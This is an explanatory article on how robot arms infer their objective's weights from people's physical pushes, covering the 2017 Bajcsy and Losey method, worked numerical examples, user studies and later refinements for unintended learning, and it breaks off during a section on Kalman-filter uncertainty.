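# Learning a Robot's Reward from Physical Corrections and Detecting Corrections It Cannot Explain

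## Robots with a designed objective and the people who push them

Learning from physical corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot uses a person's push on its arm as evidence about how to do its task. The robot starts with an objective from its designer, a numerical rule that ranks possible motions from better to worse. When someone working beside it sees that the motion is wrong, or would just prefer a different one, they correct it by pushing, pulling or twisting the arm. Since 2017, researchers have written algorithms that change the objective in response to these corrections during the task. Since 2018, they have also worked on detecting corrections that no objective available to the robot can explain.

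The usual example is a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, with a laptop and a seated person nearby. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) opens with an arm that carries the mug too high. The person knows that the mug would break if it slipped from there, so they press the arm down towards the table. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) adds cases where the arm tilts the cup, carries it over the laptop, or brings it too close to the person.

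### The objective as a weighted sum

The objective usually takes the form of a cost, a number that the robot tries to keep small. (Some papers use a reward, which is the same number with its sign reversed.) The ingredients are features. A feature is a number that the robot computes from its state, such as the height of the cup above the table. A trajectory, written ξ, is the whole sequence of states from start to goal. Adding up a feature over that sequence gives the trajectory's feature count, and Φ(ξ) stands for the list of all its feature counts. Each feature has a weight, which sets how much it matters, and θ stands for the list of weights. The cost is then

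C(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses three features for the cup. Efficiency is the sum of squared velocities, which penalises long or hurried motion. The table feature adds up the distance to the table at every step, so a positive weight on it pulls the cup down. The laptop feature is L minus the distance to the laptop within a sphere of radius L around it, and zero outside that sphere. If L is 30 centimetres, a step 50 centimetres from the laptop adds nothing and a step 10 centimetres away adds 20.

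The robot's prior objective is the set of weights it holds before anyone touches it. Suppose the designer thought only of efficiency and chose θ = (1, 0, 0), while the person at the table also cares a lot about height and would choose (0.6, 0.8, 0). Two trajectories with invented feature counts compare as follows.

| Trajectory | Efficiency | Table | Laptop | Cost, designer's weights | Cost, person's weights |
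|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The robot takes the straight trajectory, but the person prefers the low one. A real planner uses a numerical optimiser to search a continuous space of trajectories for the one that scores best under its objective, and the motors then follow it. Even if the planner finds that trajectory, the robot can still carry the coffee too high because the weights in the objective are wrong.

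Even careful designers often choose the wrong weights. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) observed in *Maximum Margin Planning* that designers of outdoor robots often knew quite clearly what behaviour they wanted, but had to find the costs that produced it by adjusting many settings by hand and watching the result. Designing for a home is harder still, because the designer has never met the person who lives there or seen the kitchen.

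### Yielding to a push and then resuming

Before 2017 most robots that responded to a push left the weights alone. The most common method was impedance control, which Hogan proposed in 1985. In the simplified version that Bajcsy and colleagues ran on their arm, the motors apply a torque

u = K(q_r − q) + B(v_r − v)

where q and v are the actual joint positions and velocities, q_r and v_r are the planned ones, K is a stiffness and B a damping. This is the law of a damped spring whose anchor moves along the planned trajectory. In a one-dimensional picture with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, a steady push of 20 newtons holds the cup 10 centimetres below its planned height. A lower K makes the arm feel softer. But q_r never changes, so once the person lets go the spring draws the arm back up to where it was going anyway. To keep the coffee low, the person has to go on pressing until the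 cup reaches the table.

Bajcsy and colleagues describe two other families of response. In collision handling, the robot stops, changes the timing of its motion, or switches to gravity compensation, in which the motors cancel only the arm's own weight so that a person can move it freely. In shared manipulation, the controller divides the lead between the robot and the person. Losey and colleagues discuss one such controller that learns from the contact and becomes less stiff as the person exerts more force. It learns how firmly to hold to a path but does not change the path itself.

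All of these schemes treat the push as a disturbance, an outside force that the robot should safely absorb or reject. That is a reasonable default for a machine that may bump into people, and it remains in use. Jaszczuk, Perdikaris and Figueroa (2026), in *Multimodal Interaction Estimation for Contact-Aware Adaptive Impedance Control*, still class human pushes as "perturbations" and ask how to tell them from the weight of an unknown load. When someone presses a coffee cup down, for example, the force readings look much like those from a heavier cup. On vertical pushes without a load, a threshold method that used force alone was right 40% of the time. Their neural network, which combines a quarter of a second of force readings with a three-dimensional view of the scene, was right 91% of the time. The controller then compensates for loads and yields more easily when a person pushes. It also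 outputs an estimate of the force for separate uses, such as inferring what the person intends.

### Learning between attempts

Other researchers did change the weights, but between attempts. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers an objective from examples of good behaviour. In Ratliff and colleagues' method, maximum margin planning, an expert supplies a path across a map, and the algorithm looks for weights under which that path scores better than every alternative, by a margin that grows with how badly the alternative departs from it. After training on routes that kept to the road, the planner kept to the road on a part of the map it had not seen. Training on routes that suggested concealment produced quite different behaviour there. Ratliff and colleagues also described an online version, in which the program plans a path, receives either the right path or a correction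 to its own, and adjusts the weights before the next problem.

Experts who can supply a nearly ideal path are scarce, and guiding every joint of a robot arm through one is hard. In coactive learning, the user only has to offer a trajectory somewhat better than the one the robot proposed. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) applied the idea to robot arms in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, and Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) gave a fuller account in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*. Their tasks included moving water near a laptop and hot coffee near a person. Users could pick a better trajectory from a ranked list on a touch screen. On the Baxter robot, they could also take hold of the arm, which became light, and move one point of the trajectory to a better place. The algorithm then shifted the weights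 by the difference in feature counts between the improved trajectory and the proposed one.

Five students trained Baxter on ten grocery-checkout tasks this way. On average, they needed about three re-rankings, two corrections by hand and five and a half minutes per task. Jain and colleagues scored each method by how well its ranking of checkout trajectories agreed with expert ratings, on a scale up to 1. Coactive learning scored 0.89 and a planner with hand-coded preferences scored 0.57. The researchers also proved a bound on average regret, where regret is how much worse a trajectory is than the best one under the person's true objective. If each improvement closes, on average, at least a fraction α of the gap to the best trajectory, the bound after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/(α√T), so four times as many rounds halve it.

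This comes close to the coffee example, including the hands on the arm, but the robot did not learn within the current task. Jain and colleagues had users inspect a proposed trajectory in a simulator before deciding what feedback to give, and the robot used the new weights for its next proposal. That is too late for a person whose cup is already moving too high. Research on shared autonomy did make inferences during the motion, using the commands of the person steering the robot. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that this was possible because the only unknown was which goal the person wanted to reach as the robot moved through free space. Inferring how a person wants the robot to reach a known goal requires a richer model of the person.

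### The noisily rational person

Inverse reinforcement learning began by assuming that people behave optimally. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) traces how quickly the field gave this up for a model of people as noisily rational, and anyone who has tried to redirect a seven-jointed arm with one hand will see why. In this model, also known as the Boltzmann model, good options are likelier than bad ones and no option is impossible. The probability of an input falls exponentially with its cost times a number β:

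P(ξ | θ, β) = exp(−β θ · Φ(ξ)) / Σ exp(−β θ · Φ(ξ′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory ξ′ the person could have asked for instead. When the person pushes the robot, ξ is the trajectory the robot assumes the person wants.

If the two trajectories in the table are the only options, the low one has a lower cost by 1 under the person's own weights. The person then chooses it 73% of the time with β = 1 and 99.995% of the time with β = 10. With β = 0, the cost drops out of the formula and they choose each trajectory half the time. Under the designer's weights, the low trajectory's cost is higher by 1, so its probability with β = 1 is 27%. With β = 1, a push towards the low trajectory is therefore about 2.7 times as likely from someone who holds the person's weights as from someone who holds the designer's, which makes the push evidence for the person's weights.

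At β = 0 the ratio is 1 and the push carries no information about the weights. Impedance control makes this assumption, because it treats human actions as random disturbances, which Losey and colleagues note means giving them all the same probability. As β grows without limit, only the best options keep any probability. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that each choice then becomes a hard constraint that the true weights must make it at least as good as every alternative. A single clumsy push could then permanently rule out the true weights. The 2022 study of rationality levels found that overestimating β especially harms the robot's inference.

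β also has no meaning apart from the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities the same, which is why Bobu and colleagues restrict θ to length 1. (Both sets of weights in the table have length 1.)

Jeon and colleagues derive this formula for a person who settles for good enough. If we know only that the person's choices are on average within some amount ε of the best, the Boltzmann distribution requires the fewest further assumptions, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. This supports the formula as a cautious default but does not show that people behave this way. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to random-utility models as a plausible alternative, in which a person always picks the option with the highest value, but the values they compare contain random errors. The formula also depends on the list of alternatives in the denominator,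 and Jeon and colleagues warn that the robot may assume the wrong list when nobody has shown the person an explicit one. The Boltzmann model is still standard, including for training language models on human preferences, where, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), developers usually treat β as a constant. Bobu and colleagues estimate β instead.

### Wishes outside the hypothesis space

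A robot's hypothesis space is the set of all cost functions it can represent. For the robot with the coffee, the space contains every weighting of efficiency, height and nearness to the laptop. The person's real preferences may not be in it. If no cost function in the space comes close to what the person wants, the space is misspecified.

Suppose the seated person wants the cup of hot coffee kept away from their body, an example Bobu and colleagues use. None of the three features measures distance from the person, so the robot has no weight to raise, whereas the designer's earlier mistake could have been fixed by raising the table feature's weight from zero. Some setting of the three weights might happen to keep the cup away from the person in one arrangement of the furniture, but it would stop working as soon as somebody moved the chair.

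The person pushes the arm away from their chest, which lengthens the trajectory and perhaps brings the cup nearer the laptop. An algorithm that can only re-weight its three features may then give the laptop less weight than the designer did, and the robot may carry the coffee over the keyboard.

The methods described so far do not protect against this. The regret proof of Jain and colleagues assumes that the user's hidden scoring function belongs to the family the robot can learn, and Bajcsy and colleagues take the relevant features as given. A longer feature list helps only with the wishes it covers, and Bobu and colleagues expect gaps even when the robot learns features from data.

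Keeping a probability for every weighting instead of a single best guess does not help either. Suppose a robot considers three weightings, equally likely at first, and the person's push has a probability of 0.001 under the first, 0.002 under the second and 0.001 under the third. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the weighting's starting probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which yields 25%, 50% and 25%. The second weighting now appears twice as likely as either of the others, even though the push had only a 1-in-500 chance under it.

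## Learning a reward from a push (2017)

Bajcsy and colleagues asked how a robot that has the right features but the wrong weights should ideally respond when somebody pushes it. They began with a decision problem that is too hard to solve while the arm is moving, then simplified it until the robot could recompute its weights and path with the person's hand still on the arm. Losey and colleagues later gave a longer account, with simulations and a second user study.

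### A decision problem with a hidden objective

A Markov decision process is a standard model of step-by-step decision-making. At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which leads to a new state and a reward, which can be negative. An agent that always knows its state can in principle work out the best action for every state in advance. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the agent has to infer it from observations as it acts.

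Bajcsy and colleagues put the person's weights in the hidden part. In cost form, their POMDP has these pieces:

- The state is the pair (s, θ). The robot measures s, the positions and velocities of its joints. Only the person knows θ, the correct weights, which stay the same throughout the task.
- The action is u_R, the torque from the robot's motors.
- The observation is u, the torque that the person's push adds at the joints.
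- The next state depends on s and on the sum of the two torques, u_R + u.
- The cost of a step is θ · φ(s) + λ‖u‖², where φ(s) lists the features at that step and λ is a positive constant.

The last term penalizes the robot for the person's effort, so if someone has to hold the arm down all the way to the table, the penalty applies at every step.

Because the robot cannot observe θ, it keeps a belief b(θ), which gives a probability to each possible set of weights, and revises it by Bayes' rule after every push. For this it needs an observation model, a formula for how likely each push is from a person with given weights. Bajcsy and colleagues used the Boltzmann model with β in effect fixed at 1. The options are now pushes, and the cost of a push depends on what happens after it. Let Q(s, u_R + u; θ) be the total cost from the present step to the end of the task if the combined torque acts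 for one step and the robot then does everything right according to θ. The model is

P(u | s, u_R; θ) ∝ exp(−Q(s, u_R + u; θ))

So the model assumes that people push as if the robot will understand immediately. Someone who has pushed three times without effect may well push differently the fourth time, and the formula doesn't account for that.

A push is an unusual observation because it also moves the arm and lowers the reward. A robot that solved the whole POMDP would predict where the person is going to push and include those pushes in its plan, and it might choose a motion partly to learn from the person's reaction. Losey and colleagues mention a more general version, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, whose solution includes the best strategy for both the person and the robot.

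No available method computes this for a real arm in time. With seven joints, s alone has 14 numbers, each feature adds a weight, and all of these take continuous values. The robot needs an answer within milliseconds, or seconds at most. Losey and colleagues point out that recent solvers could not find an exact solution within one second even for a toy problem with a four-dimensional state. They use the POMDP to define the right response, so that practical methods can be derived from it and compared. Impedance control, for example, results if the robot never revises its estimate of θ.

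### Three simplifications

The first simplification separates learning from acting. The robot plans as though it will learn θ in full at the next step, an approximation known as QMDP. Under this assumption, it has no reason to act in order to learn more or to prepare for further pushes. The POMDP therefore splits into two smaller problems: updating the belief from the latest push, then finding the best way to act given that belief. The drawback is that the robot never tries to gather information, either by moving in a way that would prompt an informative correction or by asking. But Losey and colleagues also see an advantage, because they do not want a robot that relies on people to move it. Under QMDP, the robot plans as if it were alone and uses pushes only as information.

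Next, the robot replaces its full belief over the weights with a single set, θ̂, the most probable one given the designer's weights and all the pushes so far. This is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

The third simplification is to plan one whole trajectory rather than find the best torque for every state the arm might be in, which even the smaller acting problem would require. The robot plans a trajectory x_R from start to goal with the lowest cost θ̂ · Φ(x_R) it can find, and an impedance controller tracks it. The robot replans whenever the weights change.

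In their own implementation, Losey and colleagues always replanned from the original start, although planning only from the arm's current position would have been quicker. If each new plan began wherever the person had just moved the arm, the controller would never pull against the person's hand. The person uses that resistance to tell where the robot now plans to go and whether to keep pushing.

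The learning half of the problem needs the same change. Computing Q for a single candidate θ requires knowing how the rest of the task would go under that θ, and the robot would have to do this for a continuous range of candidates. Computing the cost of a complete trajectory is much easier, since it takes one addition per step. But the person has supplied only a torque at one moment, so the robot first has to guess which trajectory they had in mind.

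### Spreading the push along the path

The robot makes this guess by bending its planned trajectory in the direction of the push:

x_D = x_R + μA⁻¹u

Here x_R and x_D are the planned and deformed trajectories, each written as a list of waypoints. The push u is a list of the same length that contains the measured torque at the current step and zeros everywhere else. The number μ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path, and the matrix A sets how the movement spreads to neighbouring waypoints.

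The formula is the solution to a small optimisation problem. Among all trajectories x, choose the one that minimises

(1/2μ)(x − x_R)ᵀA(x − x_R) − uᵀ(x − x_R)

The first term measures how far x departs from the plan, and the second rewards movement in the direction of the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives A(x − x_R) = μu, and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives the formula above.

In a path of five waypoints with a fixed start and goal, A determines how the path deforms when the person presses the middle waypoint down by 10 centimetres. If A measures ordinary Euclidean distance, it is the identity matrix, and only the middle waypoint moves, which leaves a spike in the path. If A instead adds up the squared differences between the displacements of neighbouring waypoints, it penalises large differences, and the five waypoints move by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 centimetres. This velocity norm, which Losey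 and colleagues used in their experiments, leaves a corner at the pushed point. Bajcsy and colleagues had used a norm based on acceleration, which rounds the corner off.

The idea of choosing the norm comes from *Movement Primitives via Optimization* (Dragan, Muelling and colleagues, 2015), which adapted a demonstrated movement to new endpoints by finding the closest trajectory with those endpoints. The paper showed that a common existing method does the same thing for one particular norm. With other norms, the robot could adapt the demonstration more accurately and also learn from the user how to adapt it.

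The method for turning a force into a bent path comes from Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. They wanted people to be able to change where an impedance-controlled robot was going without guiding it the whole way. In their version, a push reshapes only a stretch of the path ahead, and the robot then returns to its original course. The deformation and its speed are zero at both ends of that stretch, so the person feels no sudden jump in force. Their matrix penalises jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, because people's own reaching movements keep jerk low. They also assumed that the person would keep pushing with the same force, having found earlier evidence that such simple predictions work better than complex ones. The parameter μ works like an admittance, the amount of movement that a given force produces, so a larger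 μ makes the path easier to bend, and as μ approaches zero bending it becomes nearly impossible. In experiments on a haptic device, users exerted less force and performed better with deformation than with impedance control alone.

x_D is a crude guess at what the person wants. In the five-waypoint example, the person may want the cup 10 centimetres lower for the whole journey, but the formula lowers the neighbouring waypoints by only half that. It also doesn't change the plan's timing. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that a preference about timing would need a different way of inferring the intended trajectory, so this method is a poor fit for someone who holds the arm back because it is moving too fast. The robot mainly needs the direction in which x_D differs from x_R.

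### From the bent path to new weights

The observation model can now use trajectories in place of torques. It takes the person to want a trajectory that has a low cost under their weights and does not lie too far from the plan:

P(x_D | x_R; θ) = exp(−θ · Φ(x_D) − λ‖x_D − x_R‖²) / ∫ exp(−θ · Φ(x) − λ‖x − x_R‖²) dx

The squared distance replaces the squared torque as the measure of effort, which is reasonable because the size of the deformation is proportional to the push.

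The robot cannot compute the integral in the denominator. Laplace's method approximates an integral of this kind by fitting a bell curve around the highest point of the function. Bajcsy and colleagues placed the highest point at x_R, since that is the best trajectory the robot has found and its distance from itself is zero. They kept the height of the curve there, exp(−θ · Φ(x_R)), and in effect treated its width as the same for every θ. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the step more simply, as replacing the whole integral with the exponentiated cost of the robot's original trajectory. The result is

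P(x_D | x_R; θ) ≈ exp(−θ · [Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)] − λ‖x_D − x_R‖²)

Under this formula, a person is likely to make a push if their weights give the bent path a lower cost than the planned one. The approximation is most accurate for weights near the robot's current estimate. For very different weights, x_R is no longer close to the best trajectory, so the bell curve is centered in the wrong place.

The formula cannot be the whole story, because it has no best θ. If the bent path is cheaper than the planned one under some set of weights, doubling the weights doubles the difference and makes the push look likelier still, and so on without limit. The prior prevents this. Bajcsy and colleagues used a Gaussian distribution centred on the designer's weights θ⁰ with variance α:

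P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ⁰‖² / 2α)

By Bayes' rule, the most probable θ after one push is the one that maximises the product of the last two formulas. It is easier to maximise the logarithm. The term with λ does not contain θ and drops out, which leaves

−θ · [Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)] − ‖θ − θ⁰‖² / 2α

The derivative with respect to θ is −[Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)] − (θ − θ⁰)/α. Setting it to zero gives θ = θ⁰ − α[Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)]. If the pushes are independent of one another once θ is given, their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so each further push subtracts a further term. The update is therefore

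θ′ = θ − α(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R))

where θ is the estimate before the push and θ′ the estimate after it. If the bent path has less of some feature than the planned one, that feature's weight in the cost goes up. Losey and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign because they work with a reward.

Apart from the fixed step size α, this is the rule Jain and colleagues used between attempts. It also matches online maximum margin planning without the margin. Bajcsy and colleagues added a derivation from the POMDP and a way to get the improved trajectory from a push during the task.

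The assumption that corrections are independent is doubtful when a person makes several towards the same goal. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) argues that such corrections are interconnected and that treating them as separate events misses crucial information. Losey and colleagues cite it as extending their method to cases where independence fails.

### How firmly the prior holds

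The constant α is both the variance of the prior and the size of the learning step. Suppose the designer gave height a weight of 0. With α = 1, the prior makes a weight of 0.20 about 98% as probable as 0, so it barely favors the designer's choice. With α = 0.01, a weight of 0.20 is only 14% as probable as 0, and the same push changes the weight one hundredth as much. As α approaches zero, the weights stop changing and the robot returns to plain impedance control. The derivation doesn't determine α, so someone has to choose it.

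A stronger push also changes the weights more. Doubling the force doubles the deformation, which roughly doubles the difference in feature counts and therefore the change in the weights. The robot's responsiveness depends on the product of α and μ. A person who pushes hard will change the weights faster than someone who pushes gently, even if both want the same thing.

The logarithm of the approximate likelihood is linear in θ, so multiplying the likelihood by the Gaussian prior shifts the prior's mean without changing its variance. The variance is still α after fifty pushes, whereas in most Bayesian estimates the uncertainty shrinks and the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. The robot also keeps no record of conflicting pushes. If one push raises a weight by 0.2 and the next lowers it by 0.2, the estimate is the same as if nobody had touched the arm.

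### One push, worked through

Suppose the robot carries coffee past a laptop, and the designer gave efficiency a fixed weight and set the weights for height and the laptop penalty to 0. The person presses the arm down towards the table. Their hand also drifts sideways, moving the cup slightly closer to the laptop. The robot bends its path, adds up the features along the original and bent paths on a scale from 0 to 1, and applies the update with α = 1.

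| Feature | Count on planned path | Count on deformed path | Change | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above table | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Laptop penalty | 0.10 | 0.15 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

For height, the calculation is 0 − 1 × (0.40 − 0.60) = 0.20. Height now adds to the cost, so the robot will look for a lower path for the rest of the journey, as the person wanted.

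The weight on the laptop penalty becomes 0 − 1 × (0.15 − 0.10) = −0.05. A negative weight in a cost is a reward, so the robot now has a slight preference for being near the laptop, which the person never meant to teach. With these weights, raising the laptop count by 0.4 lowers the cost by 0.02, as much as lowering the height count by 0.1 does. A smaller α would not help, since it shrinks both changes by the same factor and leaves the accidental one a quarter the size of the intended one. To remove the preference, the person would have to push again, moving the cup away from the laptop. From 2018 onwards, researchers looked for ways to filter out such accidents and to recognise a push meant to correct something that none of the robot's features measures.

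The scale from 0 to 1 also matters because a single α applies to all features. A height in centimetres would produce weight changes a hundred times as large as the same height in metres, so Losey and colleagues normalised their features to have the same sensitivity.

A push lasts longer than one step. At every step, the robot computes the motor torque, bends the path according to any push it measures, updates the weights and plans again. When nobody is touching the arm, u is zero, x_D equals x_R and the weights don't change. While somebody pushes, the weights keep changing and the planned path moves towards the hand, until the person is satisfied and lets go.

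### Simulated tests

Losey and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, using a point that moves in a plane. The point carries coffee from a start to a goal. Its initial plan accounts only for the length of the trajectory, so it sets off in a straight line. A simulated person corrects the point whenever it strays too far from the path they want.

One simulation measured how much the simplifications reduced performance. The person wanted the coffee closer to the table, and the weight on the table feature was the only unknown. For comparison, Losey and colleagues computed the full QMDP solution, which keeps a complete belief over the weight. To make this feasible, they limited the weight to two values, 0 and 1. The correct value was 1, and the belief initially gave it a probability of 0.1. A push nine times as likely under 1 as under 0 would raise that probability to 0.5. They chose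 α so that both methods would produce the same estimate after the first push from a person who follows the observation model.

When the simulated person did follow that model, the normalised regret was 0.62 for the simplified method and 0.55 for the full QMDP solution. In another run, the person simply guided the point back to the desired path. QMDP again learned faster and had the lowest regret, because the person had to correct it at one fewer step. Both methods had far less regret here than impedance control, and Losey and colleagues call the difference between QMDP and the simplified method negligible by comparison.

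That seems fair for this task, although 0.62 is about 13% more regret than 0.55. But the full solution in this test was itself a simplification that also assumes the robot will learn θ at the next step. The test therefore measures what the robot loses by keeping one estimate and reasoning about whole trajectories. It doesn't measure how much better a robot would do if it could plan its actions to learn more. And with one unknown weight that had two possible values, a complete belief could represent little that a single number could not.

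A second simulation tested whether the robot needs the weights at all. It could instead follow x_D, its guess at the path the person wants, as in Losey and O'Malley's method. Losey and colleagues compared that method with learning the weights, using a task where the coffee should not pass over a laptop. Both methods deformed the path with the same formula. The learning robot avoided the laptop after four corrections and then followed the desired path without help. The robot that only deformed its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

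A deformation changes the path only around the place where the person pushed, while a new weight affects the plan wherever the feature occurs. Losey and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to pass two obstacles. A push away from the first increases the penalty for being near obstacles, so the robot also plans a path farther from the second before reaching it. An accidental change to a weight is also worse than a clumsy deformation, because it can affect the whole path instead of one stretch.

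### Ten people and a seven-jointed arm

Simulated people push as they are programmed to, so Bajcsy and colleagues tested whether a robot could learn from real pushes. They recruited ten members of the Berkeley university community, five men and five women aged 18 to 34, who all had technical backgrounds but had never used this robot, a seven-jointed Kinova arm called the JACO2. Each participant worked with one version that learned from pushes and another that ran the same program with the weights frozen, which amounts to impedance control. The order varied between participants.

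Participants did a practice task, in which the arm came too close to the person, and then three tasks with a cup. The arm tilted the cup in the first, carried it too high above the table in the second, and passed over a laptop in the third. Each movement took 15 seconds, and participants attempted every task twice with each version.

People's private preferences are hard to measure, so the researchers fixed the correct objective themselves. They showed participants the robot's original trajectory and the desired one, and asked them to obtain the desired one with as little interaction as possible. This made it easy to score each trajectory against the objective, but participants were following instructions rather than expressing their own preferences.

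With the learning robot, participants used less force and spent less time in contact with the arm, and both measures fell in every task. The trajectories also came closer to the desired one on the feature that needed correcting. All three differences had p-values below 0.0001, but these are probably too low, because the analysis has 116 degrees of freedom, about what 120 independent attempts would give, and the 120 attempts came from only ten people. In the survey, which has one set of answers per person for each version of the robot, participants also reported less effort with the learning robot.

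Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Survey measure | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Little effort needed to correct it | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The first three differences are large, again with p-values below 0.0001. Bajcsy and colleagues also expected people to find the learning robot more predictable, but they did not. Scores for anticipating the robot's response were almost equal, and there was no significant difference in how surprising people found the response either. One participant said that the learning robot "seemed to quickly figure out what I cared about". Another said that with a hard enough push "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things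 correctly. An arm under impedance control always springs back, which is annoying but easy to foresee. The learning arm changes weights that the person can't see, so they find out only when it starts along a new path. Second attempts went marginally better with impedance control but not with learning. Bajcsy and colleagues take this as a hint that the older method may be easier to get used to.

The comparison favoured learning in one respect, because the robot always started with the wrong objective and the version with frozen weights could never do the task properly by itself. No trials tested what happened when the objective was already right and somebody accidentally bumped the arm. In that case the arm should spring back, and a robot that learned from every push would get worse.

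Each task also had only one adjustable weight, for the feature the participant had to correct. A badly aimed push could move that weight too far or not far enough, but it could not change the weight of another feature, as happened in the worked example when pressing the cup down also taught the robot to prefer being near the laptop.

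## Separating what a person meant from what the push also changed (2018 to 2026)

In the worked example, the robot rightly raised the weight on height to 0.20 after the push, but it also set the laptop weight to −0.05 because the person's hand had drifted sideways. Losey and colleagues call this kind of accidental change unintended learning. It happens because people can rarely change just one thing about how a many-jointed arm moves. In 2018 the same researchers published a simple remedy, in which the robot changes only one weight at a time.

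### One feature at a time

The robot finds the feature whose count changed most and updates only that feature's weight. In the example push, the height count changed by 0.20 and the laptop count by 0.05, so the height weight becomes 0.20, as before, and the laptop weight stays at 0. The robot chooses again at every time step, so a person who lowers the cup and then straightens it can still teach both things in one movement.

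The underlying assumption is that a person means to change only one feature at any given moment. To infer which one, Losey and colleagues start from the planned trajectory, which is the best one under the current weights. If weight i changed slightly, the best trajectory would shift, and its feature counts would move in the direction

J_i = ∂Φ(x_R) / ∂θ_i

A perfect teacher who wanted to change only that weight would push the arm so that the feature counts moved exactly this way. Real people only come close, so the model makes a push likelier the better it lines up with J_i:

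P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|), where ΔΦ = Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)

The robot would pick the feature with the largest |J_i · ΔΦ| and assume that the person's intended change lies along that J_i. It would use the absolute value because the person may want the feature's weight to be higher or lower.

But J_i is hard to compute while somebody is pushing, since it depends on how the planner's best trajectory responds to each weight. Losey and colleagues therefore make two simplifications. They assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature, so J_i becomes a list with a 1 in place i and zeros everywhere else. The likeliest feature is then simply the one with the largest change. They also take the intended change to be that one entry of ΔΦ, with the other entries set to zero, instead of a step along the true J_i. This gives the rule

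θ_i′ = θ_i − α(Φ_i(x_D) − Φ_i(x_R))

for the feature that changed most, and no change for the others.

The rule fails when the accidental change is bigger than the intended one. Suppose someone lowers the cup a little but also twists it, so that the height count falls by 0.05 and the tilt count rises by 0.10. The robot changes only the weight on tilt, in the wrong direction, and learns nothing about height. If it had updated every weight, it would have made the same mistake about tilt but would also have raised the weight on height by 0.05.

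Losey and colleagues first compared the two rules in simulation. A robot, modelled as a point, carried coffee past a person who wanted the coffee closer to the table and had no preference about its distance from their body. When the simulated person's corrections were perfect, both rules produced the same behaviour. The researchers then added random noise to the corrections, biased towards pulling the coffee closer to the person. With this noise, the person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated all its weights at once, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time. Under the all-at-once rule, the person accidentally taught the robot that distance from the body mattered, and then had to correct that weight. The test favoured the one-at-a-time rule, though, because the weight affected by the accidental corrections was already right and needed no update.

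### Twelve people try both rules

Twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, then tried both rules on the JACO2 arm. The objective's three features were the length of the trajectory, the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's angle. In one task, only the table weight was wrong, while in the other, the arm also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which rule the robot was using, but nobody told them to teach it in any particular way.

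| One at a time, compared with all at once | Only the table weight wrong | Table and cup weights wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
| Table distance on the final learned path | Worse | Better |
| Cup angle on the final learned path | Better | Better |
| Weight updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent correcting | No significant difference | No significant difference |

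Participants also felt that the one-at-a-time robot was better at updating what they meant to change and less often learned something they had to undo. They did not report being more successful at teaching it.

The result for table distance is surprising because the task had only one wrong weight, which is what the rule assumes. Losey and colleagues suggest that learning one feature at a time becomes more useful as the teaching gets more complicated. The tilt example offers another possible explanation, though the study did not test it. Whenever a participant turned the cup more than they lowered it, the robot ignored the change in height. Those steps could still teach the robot something useful when the angle was also wrong, but they were wasted when only the height was wrong.

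### Recording how sure the robot is

Another way to handle imperfect pushes is to keep all the weights adjustable but track how uncertain each one is. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) give the example of a person who pushes the arm away from a laptop near a table. The robot learns to avoid both, although the person may not mind it carrying coffee over the table. Losey and O'Malley argue that the robot should be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table.

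Their method uses a Kalman filter, a standard way of estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights. The measurement is the set of feature counts on the corrected trajectory, which the filter treats as the counts of the person's ideal trajectory plus random noise. For a single weight that stays fixed, the update in cost form is

θ′ = θ − G(Φ(x_D) − Φ(x_R)), with G = hv / (h²v + r)

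Here v is the variance of the robot's estimate, r is the variance of the noise in the correction, and h is how much the feature count of the best trajectory falls when the weight rises by one unit. The gain G replaces the fixed step size α. After the correction, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − Gh)v.

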